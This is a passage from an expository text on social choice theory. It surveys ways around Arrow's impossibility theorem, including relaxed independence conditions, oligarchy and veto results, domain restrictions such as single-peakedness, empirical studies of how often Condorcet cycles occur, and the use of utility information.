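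Peyton Young made a further case for the Borda count in 1974, characterising it without modified independence or any similar condition. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) restates his conditions for rankings as neutrality, agreement with the voter when there is only one, a complete tie when the points balance out, and consistency. Consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters both rank *a* above *b*, they still do so when they vote together. Maskin considers consistency very strong, since few other methods satisfy it, and his ranking consistency is a much weaker substitute.

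### Other ways to relax the condition

*Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (2026) keeps part of the deletion condition. It uses a requirement called bottom independence, under which removing the alternatives at the bottom of the social ranking must not change the order of the others. The ordinary Borda count fails this requirement in Arrow's example, where *w* comes last. Removing *w* leaves *x* with 8 points and *y* and *z* with 5 each, so *z*, which had been ahead of *y*, is now tied with it.

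The Baldwin rule satisfies bottom independence because it repeatedly drops the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recounts. In Arrow's example it ranks *x* first, *y* and *z* tied, and *w* last. If *y* withdraws, the other three stay in the same order. But by Arrow's theorem, the rule must violate independence at some other profile.

Peitler and Schlag use more information than rankings. They assume that each person also has preferences over lotteries on the alternatives, so each person's utilities can be put on a scale from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best. They weaken one of Arrow's two requirements at a time, either the choice condition or menu independence. The weaker versions let a rule ignore an alternative only if everyone finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the others. Such an alternative is never anyone's unique best or worst, so it can't shift the ends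 of anyone's scale.

With stronger forms of Arrow's other conditions, and enough alternatives, each approach leads to a single rule, which adds up everyone's scaled utilities. The two rules differ in how they set the scale:

- If one weakens the choice condition, the scale runs over every conceivable alternative. For the first four children in Pearce's example, an extra toy is then worth almost nothing, while the fifth child's life is worth almost the whole scale, so *y* wins.
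- If one weakens menu independence, the scale runs only over what is available. When that is just *x* and *y*, every child gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and *x* wins by 4 to 1.

So the second approach alone does not avoid the result that Pearce's example was meant to discredit. The first avoids it but makes the answer depend on which alternatives someone counts as conceivable.

Sana and colleagues leave the condition as it is and measure how badly each rule violates it. They remove one candidate at a time, apply the rule again, and count how many swaps of neighbouring candidates separate the new ranking from the old one. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the ranking of the remaining candidates, and a score of 0.9 means that the average removal produces a tenth of a complete reversal. They applied this to 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where voters rank the candidates,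 and to simulated elections. The Borda count consistently scored higher than plurality rule, the single transferable vote (which Scotland uses), and two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates.

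## Asking less than a full social ordering

Weakening independence does not remove Arrow's requirement that the result be an ordering. The economist James Buchanan objected to that requirement in 1954. Economists expect a rational person's preferences to be transitive, but Buchanan saw no reason to expect this of a society, which is not a person. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) reprints a sentence from Buchanan's article that bases both voting and markets on "the philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility".

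Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the objection in 1962 in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* (Econlib), a chapter of their joint book. They held that only individuals choose, and that a voting rule combines their choices to produce an outcome. They saw no reason to expect such outcomes to be orderly unless one thinks of society as an organism with its own goals. They also doubted that order would be desirable even if changing the rules could produce it.

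Arrow at first defended the requirement by saying that social choices should reflect rational choice-making, which Buchanan disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave a different reason in the 1963 edition of his book: transitivity keeps the final choice from depending on the path to it. This reason doesn't treat society as a person, because a voter who loses when somebody arranges the votes in a certain order has a complaint whether or not society has goals.

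### How the path decides the winner

The economist Charles Plott developed Arrow's idea of path independence in 1973. Society divides the alternatives into smaller sets, which may overlap, chooses from each set, and then chooses again among the winners. The procedure is path independent if every initial division leads to the same final choice. Majority voting on Arrow's three policies fails this test because each policy wins under some division.

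| First-round votes | Survivors | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament or cold war; cold war or hot war | Disarmament, cold war | Disarmament |
| Cold war or hot war; disarmament or hot war | Cold war, hot war | Cold war |
| Disarmament or hot war; disarmament or cold war | Hot war, disarmament | Hot war |

Plott found that path independence does not require an ordering. It is enough for the social preference to be complete and quasi-transitive, meaning that strict preference is transitive but ties need not be. At each stage, society then chooses every available alternative to which it prefers no other.

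- An alternative that is unbeaten overall survives both rounds, because nothing can eliminate it.
- If something beats *y*, then whatever beats that thing also beats *y*, by the transitivity of strict preference. With finitely many alternatives, this chain ends at an unbeaten alternative that beats *y*. That alternative survives the first round and eliminates *y* in the second, if *y* has lasted that long.

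The final choice is therefore exactly the set of alternatives that are unbeaten overall, however the alternatives are divided. So Arrow's second argument supports a weaker requirement than the one his theorem uses.

### Sen's rule of 1969

In 1969 Amartya Sen showed that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. His rule ranks *x* at least as high as *y* unless everyone prefers *y* to *x*. It satisfies weak Pareto, and also independence, because the ranking of each pair depends only on individual preferences between those two options. Strict preference is transitive, since if everyone prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, everyone prefers *x* to *z*. Nobody is a dictator in a society of two or more, because a single dissenter produces a tie.

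Arrow's proof for two people ended with a profile in which person 1 ranks the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z* and person 2 ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Under Sen's rule, society prefers *x* to *y*, as both people do, and ranks *z* level with both *x* and *y*, because the two people disagree on those comparisons. This was a contradiction for Arrow because he required ties to be transitive. Without that requirement, the result is acceptable, and society can choose either *x* or *z*.

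The rule ranks one state above another only when everyone prefers it. Sen did not think people would generally find such a rule attractive. If ten people's preferences between two alternatives were as random as coin tosses, all ten would agree in only one case in 512, and the rule would produce a tie in the rest. When selfish people divide a cake, every division that uses the whole cake ties with every other. Arrow had started from the observation that economists need to say more than which states everyone prefers.

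Society could also leave disputed pairs unranked instead of calling them tied. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley 2021) discusses a rule that ranks *x* at least as high as *y* only if every voter does. For the profile above, it ranks *x* over *y* and does not rank *z* against either. The result is fully transitive but incomplete. Holliday and Kelley accept that such a rule may suit a small committee that values unanimity, but they consider it impractical where preferences are bound to conflict, because it gives every voter a veto.

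### Gibbard's oligarchies

Could a less timid rule than Sen's exploit the same freedom? The philosopher Frederic Schick had proposed to resolve Arrow's dilemma by denying that rational social indifference must be transitive. Allan Gibbard answered him in a paper written in 1969 and published 45 years later. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, considered any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, and whose result is always complete and quasi-transitive. With three or more alternatives and a finite society, every such rule has exactly one group of oligarchs, for whom two things hold:

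- Society prefers *x* to *y* whenever all the oligarchs do.
- Society never prefers *x* to *y* if even one oligarch prefers *y* to *x*.

Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a measure. A dictatorship is the special case in which the oligarchy has only one member, while under Sen's rule it includes everyone.

The oligarchs are the smallest decisive group. The overlap of two decisive groups is still decisive here, because the earlier argument for this depends only on the transitivity of strict preference. A finite society must therefore have a decisive group that lies inside every other.

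To see why each of its members has a veto, let Ann be an oligarch, and suppose that society prefers *y* to *x* at some profile where she prefers *x* to *y*. Keep everyone's ranking of *x* against *y*, and place a third alternative *z* as follows:

- Ann puts *x* above both *y* and *z*, and may rank *y* against *z* in any way.
- Everyone else puts *z* below both *x* and *y*.

By independence, society still prefers *y* to *x*, and it prefers *x* to *z* because everyone does. It must therefore prefer *y* to *z*. Everyone except Ann prefers *y* to *z*, and the result doesn't depend on how she ranks them. The rest of society is therefore decisive for *y* over *z*, and so for every pair. But every decisive group contains all the oligarchs, including Ann, so this is impossible and society can't overrule her.

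Dropping the requirement that ties be transitive thus replaces the dictator with a group whose members can each block any decision. Enlarging the group gives more people a say but produces more ties. A rule that treats all people alike must include everyone in the group, and if ballots contain no ties, Sen's rule is the only such rule.

Even this escape works only if the ties are of an unusual kind. People usually defend non-transitive indifference by pointing to differences too small to notice. A coffee drinker can't taste one extra grain of sugar, so he is indifferent at every step from an unsweetened cup to a very sweet one, but he can easily tell those two apart. Such preferences are semiorders, in which *x* is preferred to *y* only if it is better by more than a fixed threshold. In *Collective rationality and dictatorship* (1979), Blair and Pollak proved that Arrow's other conditions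 again imply a dictator if the social preference must be a semiorder. Two economists had claimed this earlier, one without a proof and the other with an incorrect one.

With four alternatives, the result follows from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose there are at least two oligarchs. One ranks the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and the others rank them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*. Society prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, so *x* is more than two thresholds better than *z*. Because each oligarch has a veto, *w* is tied with both *x* and *z*, but no alternative can be within one threshold of both. So there can be only one oligarch. The ties in Sen's rule come from conflict between people, which does not disappear as the differences grow.

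### Asking only that there be no cycles

If society only needs to be able to choose something, an acyclic preference is enough, meaning one whose strict part contains no cycle. A search that starts from any alternative and keeps moving to one that society prefers never returns to an earlier alternative, so if there are finitely many, it must end at one that is unbeaten. Sen's liberal paradox assumes no more consistency than acyclicity.

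Acyclicity permits rules that Gibbard's theorem excludes. Under one such rule, society prefers one alternative to another when at least three people out of four do, and otherwise the two are tied.

| | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Ann | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Ben | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Cara | *z*, *x*, *y* |
| Dan | *y*, *z*, *x* |

Among four voters, society prefers *x* to *y* by three to one and *y* to *z* by three to one, but *x* and *z* tie at two each, so strict social preference is not transitive. Still, the rule never produces a cycle over three alternatives, and it treats everyone alike. No single person has a veto, because the other three can always win together.

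This rule violates path independence. If society first chooses between *y* and *z*, *y* wins and then loses to *x*, so society chooses *x*. If it first chooses between *x* and *y*, *x* wins and then ties with *z*, so society may end up with either *x* or *z*. Anyone who accepted Arrow's second reason for transitivity has to reject this rule.

Other theorems limit how far acyclicity can help. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein published the best known in 1972. Ferejohn and Grether's *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977) states it for rules that are always acyclic and satisfy weak Pareto, independence and the positive responsiveness condition from May's theorem on majority rule. Under any such rule somebody is a vetoer, meaning that whenever that person prefers *x* to *y*, society ranks *x* at least as high as *y*.

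Positive responsiveness is a strong demand because it requires one voter's change of mind to break any tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, rules that require a supermajority for either alternative violate it. If 100 voters need a two-thirds majority, a tie at 50 to 50 remains a tie at 51 to 49. Such rules escape the 1972 theorem by leaving many pairs tied.

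Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved a theorem in 1977 that does cover supermajority rules. They replaced weak Pareto and positive responsiveness with two conditions that these rules meet: the rule treats all alternatives alike, and extra support never hurts an alternative. As Holliday and Kelley report the theorem, if the voters are divided into no more blocs than there are alternatives, at least one bloc has a veto. A profile with four blocs and four alternatives shows why.

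| | Ordering | The one claim this bloc rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* | *z* over *w* |
| Bloc 2 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* | *w* over *x* |
| Bloc 3 | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* | *x* over *y* |
| Bloc 4 | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* | *y* over *z* |

If no bloc had a veto, any three blocs that agreed could overrule the fourth. Society would then prefer *w* to *x*, *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *w*, which is a cycle. So some bloc must have a veto. When there are at least as many alternatives as voters, each bloc can be a single voter, so some voter has a veto.

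Later authors used weaker assumptions. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (1982), Blair and Pollak required only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. They found that when alternatives outnumber people, somebody can veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions. The guaranteed number depends on how many alternatives and people there are, and is less than the total. David Kelsey's *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) contains impossibility theorems about vetoes held by groups, which do not require alternatives to outnumber people.

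### How large a majority must be

If the four blocs in the table are equal in size, exactly three quarters of the voters support each step of the cycle, so a supermajority threshold of three quarters is too low to prevent cycles.

Requiring a majority of more than three quarters prevents cycles among four alternatives. Suppose that more than three quarters of the voters supported each step of a cycle, preferring *w* to *x*, *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *w*. Fewer than a quarter would fail to support any given step, so those who failed to support at least one of the four would be fewer than all the voters. At least one voter would then support all four steps, which no ordering allows. Shorter cycles are impossible for the same reason.

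For *m* alternatives, the majority must be larger than (*m* − 1)/*m*, a threshold that Holliday and Kelley trace to a 1974 paper by John Ferejohn and David Grether. In an electorate of 100, it has these consequences:

| Alternatives | Votes needed to win | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | 34 |
| 4 | 76 | 25 |
| 10 | 91 | 10 |
| 50 | 99 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

With 100 alternatives, the rule becomes Sen's rule, and everyone has a veto. Holliday and Kelley consider the threshold impractically high for many elections with more than a few candidates. A large assembly choosing among three proposals might accept a two-thirds rule. In welfare economics, the alternatives are complete social states. A change in any detail of who has what makes a different state, so the alternatives far outnumber the people. Requiring only an acyclic social preference instead of an ordering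 therefore gains very little in that setting.

Holliday and Kelley's own solution also weakens independence. In their model, society prefers *x* to *y* when the advantage of *x* over *y*, such as its margin of victory, exceeds a standard. The advantage depends only on how voters rank those two, but the standard may depend on the rest of the profile. One rule that fits the model, Split Cycle, disregards the narrowest victory in each cycle. In Maskin's example of the bridge and the tunnel, the narrowest victory is the 65% vote for doing nothing over the bridge, so the bridge remains unbeaten. If the 33% of voters who rank the options tunnel, nothing, bridge moved the tunnel to last place, the cycle would disappear and the same 65% would put doing nothing above the bridge. That violates independence, but only by turning a tie into a strict preference. Under any rule that fits the model, changes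 elsewhere on the ballots cannot reverse a strict social preference between two alternatives. Such rules need neither a dictator nor a vetoer.

### No consistency at all

Buchanan's objection applies to acyclicity as well, since acyclicity also treats society as having preferences. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) agreed that it is dubious to demand consistency of choices in themselves. Nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values. For example, a dinner guest who leaves the last apple looks inconsistent only to someone who doesn't know about manners. Sen then extended Arrow's theorem to social choices without requiring them to be internally consistent, and in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) he describes the result as an impossibility "exactly similar" to Arrow's.

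A theorem of this kind has to apply its conditions directly to choices. Weak Pareto, for example, can be stated as a rule that society may not choose *y* when *x* is available and everyone prefers *x* to *y*. But some condition must still connect choices from different sets of alternatives. Otherwise society could recalculate Borda scores using only the available alternatives, a method that satisfies Arrow's original choice condition, respects unanimity and has no dictator. Sen's theorem is therefore an answer to Buchanan only if one accepts such a condition on other grounds. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, likewise traces Arrow's result chiefly to independence combined with "fixity", essentially what Peitler and Schlag call menu independence.

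### Dropping weak Pareto instead

The economist Robert Wilson kept the full social ordering and gave up weak Pareto. His 1972 theorem retains unrestricted domain and independence, and requires only that outcomes not be imposed. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) gives the exact condition: there is no pair for which society strictly prefers *x* to *y* at every profile. With three or more alternatives, only three kinds of rule remain:

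- The rule has a dictator.
- The rule has an inverse dictator, a person whose every strict preference society reverses.
- The rule always ranks all the alternatives as equally good.

Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, states the theorem for "non-null" rules, which excludes any rule that makes society indifferent between all alternatives in every case. Arrow's stricter 1950 condition also excludes such a rule. If a group's ranking always reverses one member's preferences, that member is an inverse dictator, which Arrow's condition of positive association ruled out.

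Dropping weak Pareto therefore does not spread power among more people. *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* shows that Wilson's theorem is essentially the same result as Arrow's, although it looks more general. We can see part of the connection by taking a rule that always reverses unanimous preferences and turning each of its social rankings upside down. The new rule satisfies weak Pareto, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, and that person is an inverse dictator under the original rule.

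*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (2009) shows that when neither ballots nor social rankings contain ties, there are exactly 2*n* rules for *n* people. For each person, one rule copies their ranking and another reverses it. That makes four rules for two people, compared with the two that Tang and Lin's program found. If ties are possible, there are more rules, but independence limits how they can break a dictator's ties. Breaking them with a Borda count of everyone else's ballots, for instance, would violate independence.

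Wilson also dropped the condition against imposed outcomes. As Holliday and Kelley describe the result, the alternatives then fall into blocks, and the ranking of the blocks is fixed regardless of what people prefer. A constitution might place every peaceful policy above every warlike one, let one person rank the peaceful policies, and let another rank the warlike ones. Majority vote can rank a block of only two alternatives, and the alternatives in a block may all be tied. In any other block, one person is still a dictator or an inverse dictator.

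## Limiting the preferences people may have

At the end of his 1950 paper, Arrow reconsidered his conditions and kept almost all of them. He still saw no meaning in interpersonal comparisons, and he thought giving up a social ordering would have such radical consequences that it was worth exploring the results of keeping it. He was ready to drop the requirement that a rule work for a wide range of preferences. If preferences are sure to follow certain patterns, ordinary majority voting satisfies all the other conditions.

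### Five voters and a budget

Suppose five councillors are setting a library's yearly budget, in thousands of dollars.

| | Ranking of the budgets, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Ben | 20, 30, 40, 10, 50 |
| Cara | 30, 20, 10, 40, 50 |
| Dan | 40, 50, 30, 20, 10 |
| Eve | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

Each councillor has a favourite budget and likes the others less as they move away from it in either direction, so the profile is single-peaked. Two budgets on opposite sides of the favourite may be ranked in either order. Ben, for instance, prefers 40 to 10, and Cara prefers 10 to 40. Any one ballot without ties is single-peaked along some line, such as the one from that voter's best option to the worst, but the condition restricts profiles because all voters must share the same line. With three options in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, it allows four of the six strict rankings,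 excluding the two that put *y* last.

Duncan Black's 1948 result concerns the median voter, here Cara, because two voters favour a smaller budget than she does and two favour a larger one. Her favourite, 30, beats any larger budget. Ann and Ben like budgets less the further they rise above 30, so they vote with her. It also beats any smaller budget, because Dan and Eve like budgets less the further they fall below 30 and vote with her too. The median voter's favourite therefore beats every rival.

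Majority preference is also transitive. The voters' rankings of any three budgets are still single-peaked, so the median of the voters' favourites among the three beats the other two. The three therefore cannot form a cycle, because each budget in a cycle loses to one of the others. A vote cannot be tied either, because there are five voters and none of them ranks two budgets equally. So if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, then *x* beats *z*.

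The majority's ranking here is 30, 20, 40, 10, 50. Cara's favourite comes first, but she is not a dictator, since she prefers 10 to 40 and loses that vote.

### Even numbers and phantom voters

With an even number of voters, ties can break transitivity, as they did at the end of Arrow's proof for two people. There, person 1 ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z* and person 2 ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*, and both rankings are single-peaked along the line *z*, *x*, *y*.

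In 1980, in work on voting rules under which no one gains by casting a false ballot, Hervé Moulin introduced a solution that adds a "phantom" voter, a ballot that no real person casts. The phantom's ranking is single-peaked along the same line as everyone else's. If the phantom ranks the alternatives *x*, *z*, *y*, then its ballot and the two real ones together produce the ordering *x*, *z*, *y*. Independence holds because the phantom's ballot is the same at every profile, and weak Pareto holds because the real voters outnumber the phantom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any odd number of phantoms works as long as there are fewer phantoms than people.

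The choice of phantom can change the social ordering, though, because the phantom breaks the tie when two people disagree. In this example, a phantom who ranks the alternatives *z*, *x*, *y* makes person 2's ranking the social ordering.

### Sen's value restriction

In 1966 Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that also prevents cycles. A profile satisfies value restriction if every set of three alternatives includes one that nobody ranks best, nobody ranks worst, or nobody ranks in the middle. People who are indifferent among all three don't count.

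Single-peaked preferences satisfy the condition because nobody ranks the middle option worst. The condition also holds if a town must put an incinerator at one of three sites along a road and every resident wants it as far from home as possible, because nobody then ranks the middle site best. A third case is an option that everyone ranks either best or worst, and so never in the middle.

To see why the condition works, suppose that ballots contain no ties and that majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Any two majorities share at least one voter.

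- Someone in the first and second majorities ranks the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z*.
- Someone in the second and third ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*.
- Someone in the third and first ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*.

Suppose three voters rank three alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. Each alternative comes first once, second once and last once. Value restriction forbids this pattern by requiring that every set of three alternatives include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Under this condition, majority preference cannot cycle, and with an odd number of voters it is an ordering.

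### Two goods and one good

Some limits on preferences are too weak to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. In Arrow's example, two people share two goods, and each is selfish and wants more of both. Person 1 gets 5 units of good A and 1 of good B in state *x*, 4 and 2 in *y*, and 3 and 3 in *z*, and person 2 gets the rest. Each person may still rank the three states in any order.

Person 1 loses a unit of A and gains a unit of B in going from *x* to *y*, and again from *y* to *z*. A person who mainly wants A will rank the states *x*, *y*, *z*, and one who mainly wants B will rank them *z*, *y*, *x*. Someone who likes a balance of about two to one may put *y* first. Someone who needs either five units of A or three of B to complete a set may put *y* last, because it provides neither. Person 2's rankings can vary just as widely, so the impossibility result still holds.

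The example depends on making only those two assumptions. Economists often add a third, that people prefer a mixture of two bundles to the worse of the two. For both people, *y* is halfway between *x* and *z*, so with this assumption neither could rank it last. Their preferences over the three states would then be single-peaked, and majority voting with a phantom would work. But this solution covers only these three states, and most of the economic cases in Le Breton and Weymark's survey have no similar solution.

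If there is only one good, a selfish person can rank states only by how much of it he or she gets. Only one profile is then possible, so conditions about what happens when preferences change are met automatically. Arrow described a rule that meets the remaining conditions. It ranks states by total output, and it ranks those with equal output by any fixed ordering of the ways to divide it. Suppose one state gives person 1 two units and person 2 eight, while another gives them five and four. The rule ranks the first state higher because its total is ten units rather than nine, but person 1 prefers the second, so person 1 is not a dictator. Swapping the two people's amounts in each state shows that person 2 is not one either.

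This restriction does not help majority voting. When three selfish people divide a fixed amount of one good, every division loses to another, because two of them can always vote to share what the third has. Arrow's rule works because it applies to only a single profile, a feature that later became central to the dispute over Bergson's function. He warned against extending the argument to several goods, because total output then has no meaning without a standard of value, such as prices, and that standard usually depends on how income is distributed. He concluded that people's values had to include social norms, and that these had to be similar enough across people to avoid the impossibility.

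### More than one dimension

Black's result depends on the options lying along a single line. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must decide how much to spend on schools and how much on roads. Each has an ideal combination, which we can plot as a point on a plane, and prefers combinations closer to it. The three ideal points form a triangle.

If a proposal is not on the side joining Ann's ideal to Ben's, the nearest point on that side is closer to both ideals, so Ann and Ben will outvote Cara to move there. The same is true of the other two sides. No point lies on all three sides of a triangle, so every proposal loses to some other proposal.

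Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a point that no other can beat by majority vote normally requires a special symmetry among voters' ideal points. With five voters, for example, one voter's ideal might be at the centre while the other four form two pairs, with the two ideals in each pair lying in exactly opposite directions from the centre. A small change in one person's view can destroy this symmetry. Richard McKelvey later showed that without it, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, so whoever controls the agenda could, in principle, obtain any result.

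Requiring a larger majority can restore stability if voters' preferences are suitably distributed. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no challenger can beat the mean voter's favourite if it needs 64% of the vote to win. That threshold is much lower than the near-unanimity needed to prevent cycles among very many alternatives when preferences are unrestricted.

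### How often cycles occur

Three voters who rank three alternatives without ties can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. By the argument about overlapping majorities, a cycle in one direction requires the ballots *x*, *y*, *z*; *y*, *z*, *x*; and *z*, *x*, *y*. Three people can hold these ballots in six ways. The opposite cycle adds six more, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

In larger electorates, the standard calculation assumes that each voter picks one of the six rankings at random. *x* against *y*, *y* against *z* and *z* against *x* are the three contests round the circle, and a cycle occurs when all three go the same way. On a single random ballot, any two of them go the same way only a third of the time, which makes a cycle unlikely but not impossible. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches

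1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) traces this calculation to Guilbaud in 1952. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) finds that the exact values for odd numbers of voters are already close to the limit. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a limit of 1/16, or 6.25%, for another model, in which every possible tally of the six rankings is equally likely.

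Real voters don't choose their rankings at random. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) searched four collections of ranked ballots for Condorcet winners, which are alternatives that beat each of the others in a majority vote.

| Ballots | Contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections, including 28 within a professional association | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
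| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free website | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The website's polls with a winner averaged only 33 ballots for nine options. Ties are more likely in small polls, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Rankings from outside politics are also less orderly. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds an outright winner in 86% of a varied collection, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city was unbeaten but tied with at least one other.

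Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls the Oakland race the first documented case of such a cycle in which voters could rank every candidate.

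The widest study of national elections, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries and turned voters' ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. It found a Condorcet winner in every election except the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, which had a cycle that disappeared when the sample was weighted to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five produced a cycle. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001), used a survey to find a cycle in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

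Value restriction doesn't explain why cycles are so rare, because almost every possible ranking has some supporters in a large electorate. Barbaro and Kurella argue that cycles will be rare if voters put the centrist option last less often than the others. In survey data from the Netherlands in 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the Greens by only 8. A cycle was less close than these margins suggest, because reversing both results would take extra voters who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 5% of the sample did so. Other rankings would help reverse one result at most, or would work against the cycle.

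In most of these elections, voters' ratings reflected two or three underlying dimensions instead of one. The rarity of cycles is still compatible with McKelvey's theorem, because the theorem concerns every point in a space of possible policies, while voters choose from a handful of parties. For the same reason, the rarity of cycles in elections is weak evidence about welfare economics, where the alternatives include every way of dividing a society's goods.

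### Can discussion put people on one line?

Several political theorists have suggested that discussion prevents cycles by giving people a shared view of what is at stake, even if they still disagree about what to do. People discussing energy might come to see coal, gas and wind as lying in that order on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. They could then disagree about which source is best but still rank the others by their distance from their first choice on that line.

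*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reported the first empirical test. The test used nine Deliberative Polls, which bring a random sample of the public together for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with neutral moderators, and question panels of experts or policymakers. They rank the options before and after the event.

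For each of thirteen issues, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share of all participants whose preferences were single-peaked along it. If nobody's ranking contains ties, this share must be at least two thirds with three options and one third with four.

| Public attention to the issue | Issues | Average share before | Average change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
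|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | +14.1 points | +20.9 | +13.3 |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | +11.6 points | +13.0 | +10.3 |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 points | +8.1 | −10.6 |

The last two columns divide participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end, and cover only the ten issues with enough such questions. The average change over all thirteen issues was 10.1 points. The largest increase, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property tax revenue. The options on that issue had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

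People did not simply come to agree. The researchers measured agreement as, in effect, the chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite. It rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average. An experiment within the New Haven poll also suggests that the discussion itself caused the increase. Half the participants discussed tax sharing first and half discussed it second, and in each group most or all of the increase came during the period that included that discussion.

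The evidence is limited because nine of the thirteen issues came from polls for Texas electricity companies. Every issue also had a Condorcet winner before the weekend began, so there were no cycles for discussion to remove. List and colleagues found movement towards a condition that makes cycles less likely, mainly on subjects people had thought little about.

### Criteria in place of people

Arrow's framework also applies to rankings that don't come from people. In 1954 Kenneth May used it to explain experiments in which a single person's choices between pairs of options formed a cycle. If someone prefers whichever option is better on most criteria, each criterion plays the role of a voter, and that person's preferences can form Condorcet's cycle.

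The philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to science in 2011. Scientists judge rival theories by criteria such as fit with the data, simplicity and scope, and each criterion gives a ranking of the theories. Arrow's conditions have natural counterparts here. For example, a theory that is better on every criterion should be better overall, and no single criterion should always override the rest. If all the counterparts apply, no rule can combine the criteria into an overall ranking. Okasha argued that this threatens the rationality of choosing between theories.

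Michael Morreau replied in 2015 that the counterpart of unrestricted domain does not apply. A voter's preferences could have been different, but a theory that is simpler than another could not have been less simple and still been the same theory. Simplicity can rank given theories in only one way, so a rule need not handle profiles in which simplicity ranks them differently. Susan Hurley had made the same point about moral values in 1985, writing that a criterion cannot "change its mind". Rankings by fit can vary, since new data can favour a different theory, but there are still far fewer possible profiles than in an unrestricted domain.

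Morreau pointed out in 2014 that limiting preferences to a single profile may not avoid impossibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some relatives of Arrow's theorem apply even to a single profile. They replace independence with the requirement that if the criteria divide over one pair of theories exactly as they do over another, the overall ranking must treat both pairs the same way. A scientist has good reason to reject this requirement, because a large gain in simplicity may outweigh a slight loss of fit when a small gain would not.

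## Adding grades or comparable utilities

Rankings do not show how large each gain or loss is, so Arrow's framework excludes that information. In 1970 Amartya Sen widened the framework to let a rule use information beyond rankings, and he studied which additions avoid Arrow's result.

### Utilities and changes of scale

In Sen's framework, each person *i* has a utility function *Uᵢ*, which assigns a number to every alternative. A social welfare functional turns a list of these functions into a social preference. Arrow's conditions need only small changes. For example, independence now requires that society's ranking of *x* and *y* depend only on the numbers people assign to those two.

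Some patterns in the numbers may be accidents of the scale. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Sen dealt with this through an invariance condition, which specifies the changes of scale that make no real difference. A rule must give the same social ranking before and after any such change. The more changes the condition allows, the less information the rule can use.

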